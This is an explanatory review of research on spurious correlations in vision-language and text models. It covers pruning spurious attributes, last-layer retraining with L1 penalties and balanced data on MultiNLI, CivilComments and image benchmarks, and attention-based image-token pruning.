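Vision–language models, which match images with text, often recognise new categories better if each category name comes with a list of visual attributes. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Black Sheep in the Herd* that some of these attributes describe the surroundings rather than the object. When a language model described a mountain bike, for example, it listed wheels and a handle but also trees and a road.

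The researchers removed such attributes by hand from the lists of two existing methods, cutting about 6% of the total. Averaged over four image collections, accuracy on categories outside the training data rose from 65.3% to 67.7% for one method and from 66.1% to 67.7% for the other. Accuracy on the training categories rose by less than half a point. Because the lists became only slightly shorter, the gain probably came from which attributes the researchers removed rather than how many.

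Tian and colleagues then measured how much each attribute contributed to the model's decisions. In their examples, two of the three strongest attributes were spurious. The model relied heavily on "sea" and "lake" to recognise a fireboat, and on "grass" and "path" to recognise a park bench. A sparse model limited to the three strongest attributes would keep the spurious ones and drop most of those that describe real parts of the object.

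Their automatic method therefore combines the weights with the output of a model that takes both images and text. This model first identifies which attributes belong to the object. Any other attribute counts as spurious if its weight is higher than that of at least one attribute that does belong. The vision–language model then trains on extra images of the spurious attributes so that it learns, for instance, to tell a streetlight from a vehicle.

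Tian and colleagues tested whether the extra training reduced the reliance on surroundings by selecting test images without the spurious attributes. Across three methods and three image collections, the training raised accuracy on these images by 3.1 to 5.5 points. On the full test sets, accuracy changed much less, by between −0.2 and 1.4 points.

It also depended on selecting the right attributes. With the researchers' own rule, accuracy on new categories averaged 77.4%. Accuracy was 76.2% when they set the threshold for counting an attribute as spurious to its lowest value, which includes many harmless attributes, and 74.8% at its highest value, which misses many harmful ones.

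### Is it the penalty or the data?

Experiments with an L1 penalty on text date back to Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They found that networks that rely on a spurious feature have often learned the causal features too, but give them too little weight in the last layer. They replace that layer with a new one, trained with an L1 penalty on a small, balanced data set in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

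They tested this on two text collections with BERT, an earlier language model. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (implication, contradiction or neither), and words such as "no" and "never" often appear in the contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or not, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as sentence pairs that contain a negation and whose first sentence implies the second.

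| Last layer | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Retrained on balanced examples from the training set | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Retrained on balanced new examples | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Both retrained versions use the L1 penalty, so the 12-point difference between them on CivilComments must come mainly from the data. The network had already fitted the training examples, and its internal features for them can differ from its features for new text. The new examples avoid this problem because the network had not already fitted them.

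Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty itself on two image collections. In one, the background accompanies the type of bird. In the other, gender accompanies hair colour. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Image collection | Original | Balanced data, no L1 penalty | Balanced data and L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 87.7% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 86.0% | 88.3% |

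Retraining on balanced data added 13 points on the bird task and 39 on the hair-colour task, and the sparsity penalty added another 5 and 2 points, respectively. The researchers recommend the penalty when a model has many more features than balanced examples, as in the bird task, where the new layer had 2,048 features and only about 500 examples. They did not run the same comparison on text.

The penalty may not need to encourage sparsity, either. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, replaced the L1 penalty with a squared one and found similar performance. They suspect that L1 did not produce zeros in their experiments, because they trained the layer with ordinary gradient steps, which tend to jump across zero instead of stopping there. If they are right, their comparison does not show how a sparse last layer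 would have performed.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, used no explicit penalty and varied only the balance of the data. They made the minority groups between 5% and 100% as large as the majority groups, both in the original training data and in the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. On CivilComments and the bird images, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained layer had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same balance. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

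Balanced data therefore account for most of the improvement, and a penalty helps the model make good use of a small amount of such data. But a researcher has to know the spurious feature, or have labels that stand in for it, to balance the data deliberately.

Even a large rise in worst-group accuracy does not prove that a model has stopped using an unwanted feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined images of skin lesions, some of which showed a patch. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell considerably. The paper questions whether this retraining removes every unwanted feature from the model's decisions.

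### When pruning keeps the shortcut

Removing inputs can also discard the ones a model needs. Hein and Diepold's grid-world model attended to a single cell, but without feedback on its attention, it often attended to the agent's cell instead of the target's. Pruning methods for large vision–language models run a similar risk when they use attention to decide which parts of an image to keep.

*CausalPrune* (2026) compares one such method, FastV, with a method that estimates the causal importance of each image token. The causal method was only about 0.2 percentage points more accurate when the spurious correlation between image and text was weak, but over 3 points more accurate when it was strong. Attention was therefore a reasonable guide to which image tokens mattered unless the image contained misleading context.

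The scale of this comparison is unclear because the paper describes the strength of the correlation as an average cosine similarity, but some of its values are above 4, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. Both models are pruned, so the comparison does not show that pruning increases a model's reliance on shortcuts. The result suggests that pruning by attention is least reliable when shortcuts are strong. If a model already gives most of its attention to the sea around a fireboat, such pruning will keep the sea and may remove parts of the boat.
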